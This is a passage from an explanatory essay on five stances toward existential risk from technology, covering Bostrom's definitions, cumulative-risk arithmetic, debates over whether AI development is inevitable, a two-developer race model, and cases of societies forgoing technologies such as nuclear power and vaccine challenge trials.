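# Stances toward existential risk from technology: inevitabilism, precaution, the proactionary principle, techno-optimism and techno-progressive management

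## What are the five stances, and where do they disagree?

Existential risk from technology is the danger that something people build will end human civilisation or cripple it for good. Nuclear arsenals and engineered viruses are familiar examples, and much of the recent argument concerns machines more intelligent than their makers. The worry is fairly recent. Scientists largely denied that any species could die out until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that certain bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. According to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), it was not until the second half of the twentieth century that scientists agreed on any mechanism that could kill off humanity, other than the slow running-down of the universe. Nuclear weapons were one such mechanism, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other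 scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The study of existential risk became a separate academic field only in the early 2000s.

People who accept that technology poses an existential risk still disagree about what to do. Five stances cover much of the disagreement: inevitabilism, the precautionary principle, the proactionary principle, techno-optimism and techno-progressive management. Their names arose separately, in environmental policy, in Silicon Valley and among transhumanists (people who want to use technology to extend human capacities). The stances fit together awkwardly, partly because nobody designed them as a set.

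### What counts as an existential risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

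*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divides existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly attain. In the third, flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but wastes nearly all of the value it could have produced. In the fourth, subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses everything. On this definition, a world government that froze technology for ever would cause an existential catastrophe even if nobody died of it.

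To justify drawing the line at total and permanent loss, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest gap between peace and the first war. Parfit saw it between the two wars, because only the second prevents all the history that would have followed.

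Not everyone accepts the definition. Beard and Torres trace the early field to a transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook, which would explain why a future without advanced technology counts as a disaster in itself. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom set the threshold needlessly high and so put historical violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model of growth and survival, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) count only extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. By their definition, a comfortable plateau is not a catastrophe, though staying there may still be dangerous.

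### Background risk and transition risk

Some dangers grow with time spent exposed to them. The chance that an asteroid of a given size hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that it does so by 2029, to take the example in EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, simply because there is one more year in which it can happen. This is background risk. Transition risk is different: people incur it once, when they introduce a new technology. The usual example is the first artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) depicts that risk as a spike, after which the total probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the machine can prevent later ones. (Many writers say "state risk" and "step risk", terms usually credited to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.)

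Background risk is easy to underestimate because the yearly figure looks so small. Let p be the probability of catastrophe in any one year. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. If p stays constant and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the cumulative risk is whatever remains:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk is 0.1% a year (p = 0.001), the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the cumulative risk is about 63%. Adding up the yearly risks would give 100%, which is wrong because each year's risk applies only if civilisation has survived all the previous years.

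The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed the same 0.1% annual risk of extinction when it set its discount rate. Bostrom points out that this amounts to 9.5% in a century. The risk from natural hazards alone seems far lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year, or under 0.12% over a thousand years. If the Stern Review's assumption is anywhere near right, nearly all of the danger comes from human activity.

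The formula also lets us compare the two sorts of risk. A single transition with a 9.5% chance of catastrophe reduces the chance of survival as much as a century of waiting with a 0.1% risk each year.

### The five stances

An inevitabilist holds that someone will develop a given technology regardless of what particular people or governments choose. The founders of the AI company Mechanize defended such a view in a 2025 essay. Bostrom gave a hedged version in 2002, writing that probably nobody can prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Technological determinism is the broader thesis that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it.

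The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective measures against a serious threat before science has established the harm. The English name translates *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a term from West German environmental policy of the 1970s. A clear example is the watchdog group ETC's call for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until its safety issues are settled. Hughes (2007) takes this call as one of his starting points in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*.

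Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, framed the proactionary principle as a reply to the precautionary principle. More puts freedom to innovate first. He argues that anyone who proposes a restriction must justify it and count the benefits that people would forgo.

Techno-optimism is the view that technology does, or can, play a key part in making good outcomes prevail over bad ones. Its best-known recent champion is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published a techno-optimist manifesto in 2023. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that became prominent that year, favours unrestricted technological progress, especially in AI.

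Techno-progressive management is the view that powerful technologies should go ahead under democratic regulation that shapes which come first, how safe they are and who gets them. The name refers to progressive politics and was in use among transhumanists by 1999. James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist, represents the view here. He wants democratic mechanisms and public institutions both to regulate the risks and to secure equal access. His 2007 chapter contrasts global regulation with relinquishment, the decision not to develop a technology or to abandon it. The computer scientist Bill Joy had urged relinquishment in 2000 for several emerging fields at once.

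### Why one person can hold several

The five stances are different kinds of thing, so people have to argue about them in different ways. Inevitabilism is a factual claim, so historical evidence can count against it. Precaution and the proactionary principle are decision rules, which cannot be true or false, so people judge them by the choices they lead to. Techno-optimism combines a prediction about what technology will do with a value judgement about which outcomes are good, and a critic may accept either one without the other. Techno-progressive management is a policy programme, which someone could admire while believing that no government could carry it out.

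Bostrom's 2002 paper shows how far the stances overlap. He leans towards inevitabilism on commercial technologies, but he also wants superintelligence early because it would help to reduce other dangers, which is a techno-optimist's reason. His strongly precautionary view is that countries may have to use force against a state that develops dangerous nanotechnology without adequate regulation, even before that state has attacked anyone. He would prefer that most nations agree voluntarily to regulation and monitoring, a position similar to Hughes's.

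Some of these stances cannot be combined. A strict precautionary rule and More's proactionary principle give opposite answers to the same decision whenever there is little evidence. Inevitabilism is hard to reconcile with demands for a permanent ban, but it is compatible with demands for safeguards.

### Four questions that divide them

*Can anyone prevent or steer development?* Someone can doubt that bans will work and still think development can be steered. Bostrom thought it extremely hard to enforce a ban completely in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance, at least for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals still prevents most of the damage, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines might end humanity. He did think people could change how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps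 in what order. He coined the term "differential technological development" for the policy of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first.

*Who bears the burden of proof?* The side that bears the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and it loses if it can't. Suppose a company wants to release a modified bacterium, and no feasible study can show whether it will spread. Under a strict precautionary rule, the company loses because it can't demonstrate safety. If the burden lies with those who want restrictions, they lose because they can't demonstrate harm. The two rules lead to opposite decisions even if both sides agree on every fact. A third approach is to assign a probability to the unknown outcome. Bostrom compares an untested danger to a cave that may hold a hungry lion, which is unsafe in the sense that matters for a decision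 even if it turns out to be empty. Whether to go in depends on the expected harm and the expected benefit, and neither side wins by default.

*How do forgone benefits and the dangers of standing still count?* Halting a technology deprives people of its benefits and leaves them exposed to background risks that it might have reduced. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and argues that all the available paths are risky. A later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) observes that a growing literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe, and that this assumption fails if any risky technology already exists.

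The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. Bostrom's 2026 calculation covers only people now alive, for whom a twenty-year delay can be fatal. His 2013 paper covers everyone who might ever live, so he could call a delay of several million years "brief".

*Can people correct errors afterwards?* Most safety rules come from accidents, which survivors investigate so that the next design is better. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* argues that this method cannot work for extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. People would have to anticipate the danger and accept the burdens of prevention in advance. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) treats existential risk as an opportunity to extend human capability. Its author has more faith in recovery and accuses Bostrom of severely underestimating how well human intelligence adapts. Restrictions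 can also be hard to undo. Bostrom mentions that a stable global regime that blocks technological change could lead to permanent stagnation, and he warns that speculative alarm could be used to justify oppressive security bureaucracies.

The table gives the answers of a typical holder of each stance and notes where a stance leaves a question open. Individual writers depart from these answers.

| Stance | Can anyone prevent or steer development? | Who bears the burden of proof? | How do forgone benefits and standing still count? | Can people correct errors afterwards? |
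|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inevitabilism | Nobody can prevent it; milder versions allow some influence on pace and order | Hardly matters, since no verdict will stop development | Standing still is not an available option | Open |
| Precautionary principle | Yes, at least enough for protective measures to work | The developer, in strict versions | Little in strict versions; more in versions that weigh costs | Assume not, where the harm is serious |
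| Proactionary principle | Yes, and needless restriction is the main worry | Whoever proposes the restriction | In full, alongside the possible harms | Usually, through experiment and revision |
| Techno-optimism | Yes: people can speed progress up or hold it back | No fixed rule; advocates usually look to the critics | Heavily, since technology is a chief source of both welfare and safety | Often, with the help of later technology |
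| Techno-progressive management | Yes, through democratic and international regulation | Public authorities decide, according to the hazard | They count, and so does who receives the benefits | Sometimes; regulators must act early where not |

### Inevitable development and inevitable catastrophe

Inevitabilism, as used here, is the belief that a technology will inevitably be developed. Fatalism is the belief that catastrophe will come whatever anyone does, and neither belief implies the other. An inevitabilist may expect the technology to turn out very well. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point no matter what, and he considered it misguided to put the overall probability of existential disaster below 25%. Yet he wrote the paper to help people improve those odds.

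Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are the reverse case. Bostrom reports that they think superintelligence would almost certainly bring doom, and that they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI. Their pessimism is conditional, since campaigning for a ban would make no sense if they thought development, or death, was coming regardless.

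Hughes has treated fatalism itself as a bias. In an abstract reproduced in the post *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), he compares modern techno-utopian and techno-apocalyptic talk to older millennial movements, and links both to misjudged risks and fatalistic responses.

The cumulative-risk formula supports fatalism unless the yearly risk p falls fast enough. If p stays at 0.1%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000, and it approaches zero over longer periods. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that long-run survival remains possible so long as the yearly risks, added up over all future time, come to a finite total. If the 0.1% halved every century, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe would be about 82%.

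## Is the development of a dangerous technology inevitable?

If inevitabilism is true, the other four stances have much less to argue about, so the evidence for it comes first.

### The argument from Mechanize

The fullest recent defence of inevitability is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human work. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than a ship's captain who picks a course. On this view, people can put barriers in the water's way, but it will still reach the valley floor.

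Their argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on other inventions. Telescopes required lens grinding, and electric light required generators. They call this structure the tech tree. Because physics determines these dependencies, they say that people discover the tree rather than design it.

Once the prerequisites exist, invention tends to follow quickly, and often in more than one place. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for the telephone patent on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice for an almost identical design. The sociologist Robert Merton held that independent multiple discovery is "in principle the dominant pattern"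 in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. In AI, by one estimate, enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

Societies that never met have developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés landed in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europe for over 10,000 years. Both nevertheless had irrigated farming, street grids around public plazas, a concept of zero, currency, and a monarch with a hereditary nobility and tax officials. Some inevitabilists compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved independently but share a lens, an iris and a retina. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

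Barnett and colleagues argue that attempts to prevent a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages fail, because a nation that refuses it falls behind those that accept it. They therefore expect autonomous AI agents to outcompete the AI many people hope for, which would assist workers, and full automation to follow. A vacuum cleaner helps somebody clean a room, but a robot that cleans the room by itself needs no worker, and a factory can make a thousand such robots for a thousand rooms. They apply the same reasoning to almost every job.

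Mechanize concedes in its essay that delay and regulation may be possible, but rules out forgoing a transformative technology altogether. Both Mechanize and its critic Drago have a commercial interest in their conclusions, though this doesn't settle who is right. Mechanize sells training environments to AI developers, and its essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply, named after Calvin's doctrine of predestination, treats the essay as a recruiting pitch. Drago's own company, Workshop Labs, is working on AI models that each serve a single user, which he offers as an alternative to full automation.

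### What simultaneous discovery and convergence can show

Multiple discovery is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had died young, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. Both lived in industrial countries that wanted the metal and rewarded inventors, so we can learn little from their coincidence about what happens when governments and funders do not want a technology to exist. The sample is also incomplete, because historians can count inventions made by one person or by two, but have no record of feasible inventions that nobody made.

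The comparison of Aztecs and Spaniards is similarly selective. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that civilisations developed independently of one another. Drago points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, even though the Maya built a raised and paved road more than sixty miles long. He doubts the usual explanation, that they lacked draught animals, because people can push a wheelbarrow and because the Incas used llamas to carry loads but never to pull carts. He also cites a geared astronomical computer that Greeks built in the second century BC, after which nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD, and the recipe for Roman concrete, which builders lost for most of two millennia.

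An inevitabilist can answer that all of these technologies did spread in the end. Drago calls this answer unfalsifiable because any missing technology can be explained as either not having arrived yet or not offering a decisive advantage. The objection is fair to the essay as written. A defender could make the argument testable by adding dates, but then the wheel would count against it. Carts were in use in Eurasia by the fourth millennium BC, so convergence took some five thousand years, a delay long enough to satisfy nearly everyone who wants to postpone a dangerous technology.

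### Competition between states and firms

The wheel finally reached Mexico with an invading army. Conquest and trade support the inevitabilist case better than the tech tree does, because they explain how a technology can spread even among people who would rather not have it.

Political scientists use the term military-economic adaptationism for the way competition between societies spreads technology. Societies adopt technologies for many reasons, including religious and aesthetic ones, but some technologies happen to make a society more productive or better at war. That society then grows, conquers its neighbours or undersells them, and the neighbours who survive are mostly those who copied it. Eventually the effective technology is everywhere, even though every society was free to refuse it at every step. Natural selection similarly spreads useful traits without any animal intending it.

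Because the process operates on large scales, it gives some reason to expect that most states a century from now will use whatever wins wars and lowers costs, but much less reason to expect that a particular firm will build a particular machine by 2030. It is weak where the advantage comes slowly. Its strength also depends on the distribution of power among states, since a country without dangerous rivals can be choosy about what it adopts.

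Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about AI, objects to describing technology as inevitable. On his site, Obsolete, he quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told the *New York Times* in 2019 that technology happens because it is possible. Lovely also describes the manifesto of effective accelerationism, which derives the inevitability of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at human level) from the second law of thermodynamics. He replies that technology comes from deliberate human choices, and that people can shape the forces behind those choices. This easily answers the thermodynamic argument, since the second law is compatible with many technological histories, including ones in which nobody builds AGI. It doesn't answer the argument from competition, because competition selects among deliberate choices, and many free decisions can together produce a result that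 nobody could have prevented alone. To answer that argument, Lovely needs cases in which people held back despite an advantage. He offers some in *The Guardian*, including the biologists who first banned and then regulated recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s.

Barnett and colleagues respond to cases of restraint by arguing that a technology is easy to give up when it has a substitute. Countries can do without nuclear power because they have coal, gas and dams. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. Similarly, British machinery leaked abroad in the early nineteenth century despite an export ban, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

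Drago notes that this thesis is narrower than the essay's opening one. The essay first claims that technologies appear almost by themselves once their prerequisites exist, and later that only those with overwhelming advantages are certain to appear. He also thinks the energy example weakens the essay's argument, because people can create substitutes. For a long time nothing could compete with fossil fuels on price, but solar and wind power became competitive after governments and investors funded them through years of losses. The best reply in the essay's defense is that this took decades, and that a substitute for autonomous AI would have to match it in nearly every line of work. Nuclear weapons also support the essay only in part. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, recalls that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted the bomb, and none has it. Determined effort kept the weapons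 from spreading to every country that wanted them, though it came too late to prevent their invention.

### The technological completion conjecture

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) presents a more careful, philosophical version of the idea, called the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, where "possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. It applies to capabilities, not particular devices. If funders neglect one route to a capability, people may reach it by another, or instruments may improve until the neglected route takes hardly any effort.

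Bostrom says that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be too difficult to reach even with endless effort. Or people might never develop something they could have developed, even while research in general continues. A successful permanent ban would be an example of the second. The conjecture therefore can't be used to prove that bans must fail, because accepting it already means assuming that no selective ban lasts forever.

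The difficulty of stopping technological development permanently supports the assumption. In the same paper, Bostrom asks what it would take for humanity to stop developing technology at some level and stay there. Enough people would have to want it. The decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement, and then hold for tens of thousands of years or longer. The means of enforcement would also have to leave the human condition roughly as it was, which rules out, say, a worldwide system for reprogramming people's motives. These conditions for a permanent global halt are very demanding, but a fifty-year moratorium on a single technology would have to meet only much weaker versions of them.

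Even if the conjecture is true and its condition is met, much remains undecided. Bostrom thinks the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on the laws and cultures in place when they do, and on chance. People might obtain a capability and never use it. He also allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might have come at a very different time, or not at all.

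Even if people eventually develop every possible technology, catastrophe is inevitable only if the yearly risk does not fall fast enough. Bostrom describes the view that the next few centuries are a critical phase, after which superintelligent planning, or settlements scattered across many solar systems, would make civilisation far harder to destroy. Suppose ten dangerous inventions lie ahead, each with an independent 5% chance of ending civilisation when it arrives and no danger afterwards. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If such inventions kept arriving without end, each as dangerous as the last, catastrophe would be inevitable.

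### Eventually, by a date, in an order, in a form

Calling a technology "inevitable" can mean that people will build it eventually, by a given date, before or after certain others, or in a given form. The slogan in the Mechanize essay, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order and the same way, includes all of these claims except the one about dates. The evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

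Borretti objects that "inevitable," with no time limit, covers the entire future, in which almost anything will happen. Human extinction is inevitable in that sense too, if only because of thermodynamics. He suggests "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years. More precisely, a technology is n-inevitable if it is almost certain to arrive within n years under every policy that people could realistically adopt. A technology that will probably arrive within ten years on present plans may be far from 10-inevitable, because a different policy could delay it.

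Strict rules can greatly delay a technology even if it is almost certain to arrive eventually. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of arriving in any year under loose rules and a 2% chance under strict ones. The chance that it arrives within ten years is then 89% under the loose rules and 18% under the strict ones. Within 500 years, the chance exceeds 99.9% under both. An inevitabilist and a regulator could both accept these figures.

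Giving a date also makes it possible to show that a forecast was wrong. Karpf writes in *the myth of technological inevitability* that *WIRED* magazine regularly told its readers between 1997 and 2002 that human cloning was the future and that they ought to get used to it. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a competitive edge, so its absence for a single generation is little evidence that it isn't inevitable. They may be right, but this defence means giving up any claim about when human cloning will arrive.

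For AI, Borretti denies that superintelligence is inevitable within the often-mentioned five or ten years, mainly because so few organisations can advance the field. He counts two frontier companies, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move the frontier slightly and whose researchers keep changing employers. He also counts only two countries in the race, the United States and China. He contrasts this with a lone genius training a superintelligence on a laptop, which no government could prevent. The count of two companies is debatable, since Google DeepMind and several Chinese firms also train very large models. His broader point still holds for six or seven companies, because regulators can find that many if they all need enormous data centres. It weakens as the number grows. If computing gets cheaper and methods leak out, hundreds of groups may be able to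 do work in twenty years that only a few companies can afford now.

The tech tree constrains the order of inventions less than it appears to, because dependencies fix the order only within a branch. If two independent branches have three inventions each, people can complete the six inventions in 20 different orders without violating a dependency. Drago makes the same point with weapons, noting that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields, and that methods of defending computers need not come after methods of attacking them. If a dangerous technology and the protection against it lie on separate branches, the tree does not determine which comes first.

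The argument about cleaning robots, which concerns the form technology takes, is economic and could well be right in the long run. Drago counters that tools which assist people could stay competitive for a long time. They have more individual customers than automation has corporate buyers, so their makers would learn faster, and costs might fall as they did with solar panels. He admits that this is speculative. He was also writing when AI agents were clumsy and assistive tools were plainly more useful, and agents have improved a great deal since. Competition may select for cheap and capable systems without selecting every feature, such as who owns them or how closely people supervise them. But it probably does favour one answer to the question at the centre of the dispute, which is whether a human remains necessary.

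### From "inevitable" to "so hasten it"

Barnett and colleagues say the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. Inevitability cannot settle that choice. As Borretti remarks, everyone will die, but nobody takes this as a reason to die today. The case for hastening automation also needs the premise that an earlier arrival would be better, which Barnett and colleagues supply in a short closing section. They expect enormous wealth, cures that might lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain.

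Some people who share much of their determinism are unconvinced. The blogger keller, who accepts the label "technodeterminist", complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that this half of the essay gets a paragraph and a half of possibilities and no argument. The blogger does accept that technology shapes society. Rice, for example, needs shared irrigation and so encourages collective control, while wheat suits the family farm. By the same reasoning, a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to treat them well, which makes keller more worried about automation.

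Keller also argues that how a change happens matters even if the change is inevitable. Britain was probably going to lose its large colonies, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, whereas in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Moving faster towards an automated economy leaves less time to plan for it. Keller acknowledges that delay also does harm, and expects campaigns against self-driving cars, for example, to lead to deaths. So whether to move faster depends on whether an extra year of preparation reduces the danger enough to outweigh the benefits people lose in that year.

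There is something odd, too, about telling software engineers that they can bring the date forward while telling everyone else that they can't affect the outcome. If the date can move one way, why not the other? The inevitabilist has a decent answer. The technology arrives as soon as the first developer finishes, so the arrival date is the earliest of all the developers' dates:

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ)

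Any developer close to the front can bring forward the date a dangerous technology arrives on its own, but delaying that date requires everyone who would have finished before the new date to slow down. If the leader is six months ahead and stops while nobody else does, the technology arrives six months later. This is what is right about the argument "if we don't build it, someone else will", and it is why the number of frontier developers matters so much. If there are two and the gap between them is wide, the leader's decision to stop could delay the technology by years, whereas if there are twenty close together, it would delay it hardly at all.

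Drago thinks individuals have more influence than this suggests, because so few people can do the work. Meta reportedly had to raise its offer to one AI researcher from a billion dollars to a billion and a half before he accepted. When skills are that scarce, refusing to join a project slows it down, at least until high pay draws more people into the field. Drago adds that incentives do not excuse anyone from moral responsibility for what they build. He is less persuasive when he says that people who truly believed in inevitability would have no need to act. He argues that Marx and Calvin, by writing and preaching, behaved as if their own claims of inevitability were wrong. But someone can be sure that something will happen and still work to make it happen sooner, or to be the one who profits.

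### A race between two developers

A small model is the easiest way to examine the fear that a rival will go ahead regardless. Two developers, A and B, each decide once, at the same time, whether to hold back or race. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, that developer gets 4 and the other gets 1. If at least one races, there is also a probability d of a catastrophe, in which case both get 0 instead.

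| A | B | Payoffs (A, B) without the risk | With risk d | With d = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4, 1 | 4(1 − d), 1 − d | 2.4, 0.6 |
| Holds back | Races | 1, 4 | 1 − d, 4(1 − d) | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Races | Races | 2, 2 | 2(1 − d), 2(1 − d) | 1.2, 1.2 |

Without the risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The same is true for B, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Both racing is the outcome the inevitabilist predicts, and it is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither gains by changing course alone.

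A large enough shared risk of catastrophe changes this. If B holds back, A gets a certain 3 by holding back too and 4(1 − d) by racing, so holding back is better whenever d is above 25%. Above that threshold, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but so is mutual racing. If B races, A faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it joins in, and it loses the race if it holds back. A gets 2(1 − d) by racing and only 1 − d by holding back, so racing is better for every d below 100%.

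Which equilibrium they reach depends on trust. Let q be the probability that A assigns to B's holding back. Comparing the expected payoffs, A should hold back when

q > (1 − d) / 3d

A has to be about 78% confident that B will show restraint if d is 30%, 50% confident if d is 40%, and 33% confident if d is 50%. Stopping a race therefore takes less trust when everyone considers it dangerous, though it still takes some.

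This result depends on the developers being alike, choosing only once, being unable to sign a binding agreement, and agreeing on d. It also depends on payoffs that make catastrophe only slightly worse than losing the race. If catastrophe were worth −6, restraint would become an equilibrium at d = 10%. The model also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If one racer brings a 10% risk, mutual racing remains an equilibrium unless a second racer raises the risk above 55%. Restraint is harder with more developers. If ten developers are each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all nine of any one developer's rivals do so is only about 39%.

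The assumption about d matters most in practice. Borretti rejects the claim that China will build superintelligence if the West does not. He argues that if Western governments can see it would be catastrophic, China's government can too. In the model's terms, he is claiming that d is well above 25% and that both sides know it. But the race returns if just one developer puts d at 10%. That developer expects 3.6 from racing alone, prefers it to 3, and will race whatever the other does. The other then does best to race as well, even if it believes that d is 50%.

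Critics of the Mechanize essay also argue that it treats today's poor coordination as permanent. States and companies can inspect each other's data centres, make their own restraint depend on what they find, and build institutions that punish defectors, all of which would raise q or change the payoffs. An inevitabilist can fairly answer that nobody has yet built such institutions for AI at anything near the necessary scale, and that they would have to work before the technology arrives.

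## Have societies given up technologies they could have built?

If competition makes powerful technologies inevitable, there should be few that people could have built and had strong reasons to build, but didn't. Two research projects have looked for such cases, using very different criteria.

### Two collections of cases

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, includes a case in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* only if somebody stood to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up out of concern for harms that would not fall on them directly. A company that drops a drug because the trials would wrong the volunteers qualifies, but one that drops it because it would lose money does not.

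Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts has investigated three cases in depth: solar geoengineering, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to a disease. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more candidates that the group has not investigated, including airships, fracking and human genetic engineering.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, searched much more widely. His survey lists about 160 candidate cases, though he says many still need a lot of analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), his essay on the survey, covers delays as well as refusals, whatever the motive. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, seemingly because nobody noticed how easy it would be to make. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament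 had banned them. Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

The longer list is weaker evidence of restraint, because a society can't choose not to build something nobody has thought of. Some of the explanations are also doubtful. Maas suggests that electric cars, which were level with petrol cars in the American market in the 1900s, lost out because buyers came to see petrol engines as more masculine. But petrol held far more energy per kilogram than any battery of the time, which seems a likelier reason.

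Neither collection can show how often restraint succeeds, because both list refusals without comparing them with the tempting and dangerous technologies that people built. They can still refute the claim that restraint never happens, and they give some idea of what societies sacrifice for it.

### Nuclear power and vaccine trials

Nuclear power makes a good test because countries with access to the same technology chose differently. France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy held a referendum in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had shut all four of its plants by 1990. The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and none begun between 1978 and 2013 was finished.

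Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates what the United States loses through its rules on nuclear power. If a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, came from nuclear plants instead of coal, and each megawatt-hour cost $20 less under better rules, the country would save $16 billion a year. Coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power 0.03, so the switch would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. If the nuclear plants replaced natural gas instead, they would save hardly any money and prevent about 2,000 early deaths a year. Gas has taken over much of coal's share of the American market since 2010, so the lower figures are probably closer to the losses today.

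Germany's decision to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident was more deliberate. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them cost $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and climate damage and caused 1,100 early deaths a year. The estimated benefit from avoiding nuclear waste and accident risk was $0.2 billion.

The estimates for challenge trials are larger and less certain. Vaccine developers normally give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who falls ill. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose volunteers to the disease, so they need far fewer people and can finish in two months. A campaign group found 38,000 people willing to join COVID-19 challenge trials, but the first one ran only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts (2023) attributes much of the caution to ethics review boards, which get little credit when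 a study succeeds and a lot of blame when one goes wrong.

The ordinary final-stage trials of 2020 took four months, so challenge trials might have saved two months. Heninger spreads the pandemic's total American toll evenly over 25 months and gets a loss of $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives for those two months. When he instead compares monthly deaths before and after the vaccines arrived, he gets only 20,000 lives. Both estimates assume that researchers could have been ready by July 2020, but he says preparation takes at least eight months and usually more than a year, and scientists had identified the virus only that January.

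A large loss to society doesn't prove that anyone in particular was tempted. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, considers this the biggest reason to doubt the three cases. For example, clean air benefits everyone downwind of a power station, whether or not they pay the company that runs it. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions by launching their vaccines two months earlier, but Korzekwa is unsure, because demand was not changing that quickly. Korzekwa can't tell whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion.

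### Recombinant DNA and human cloning

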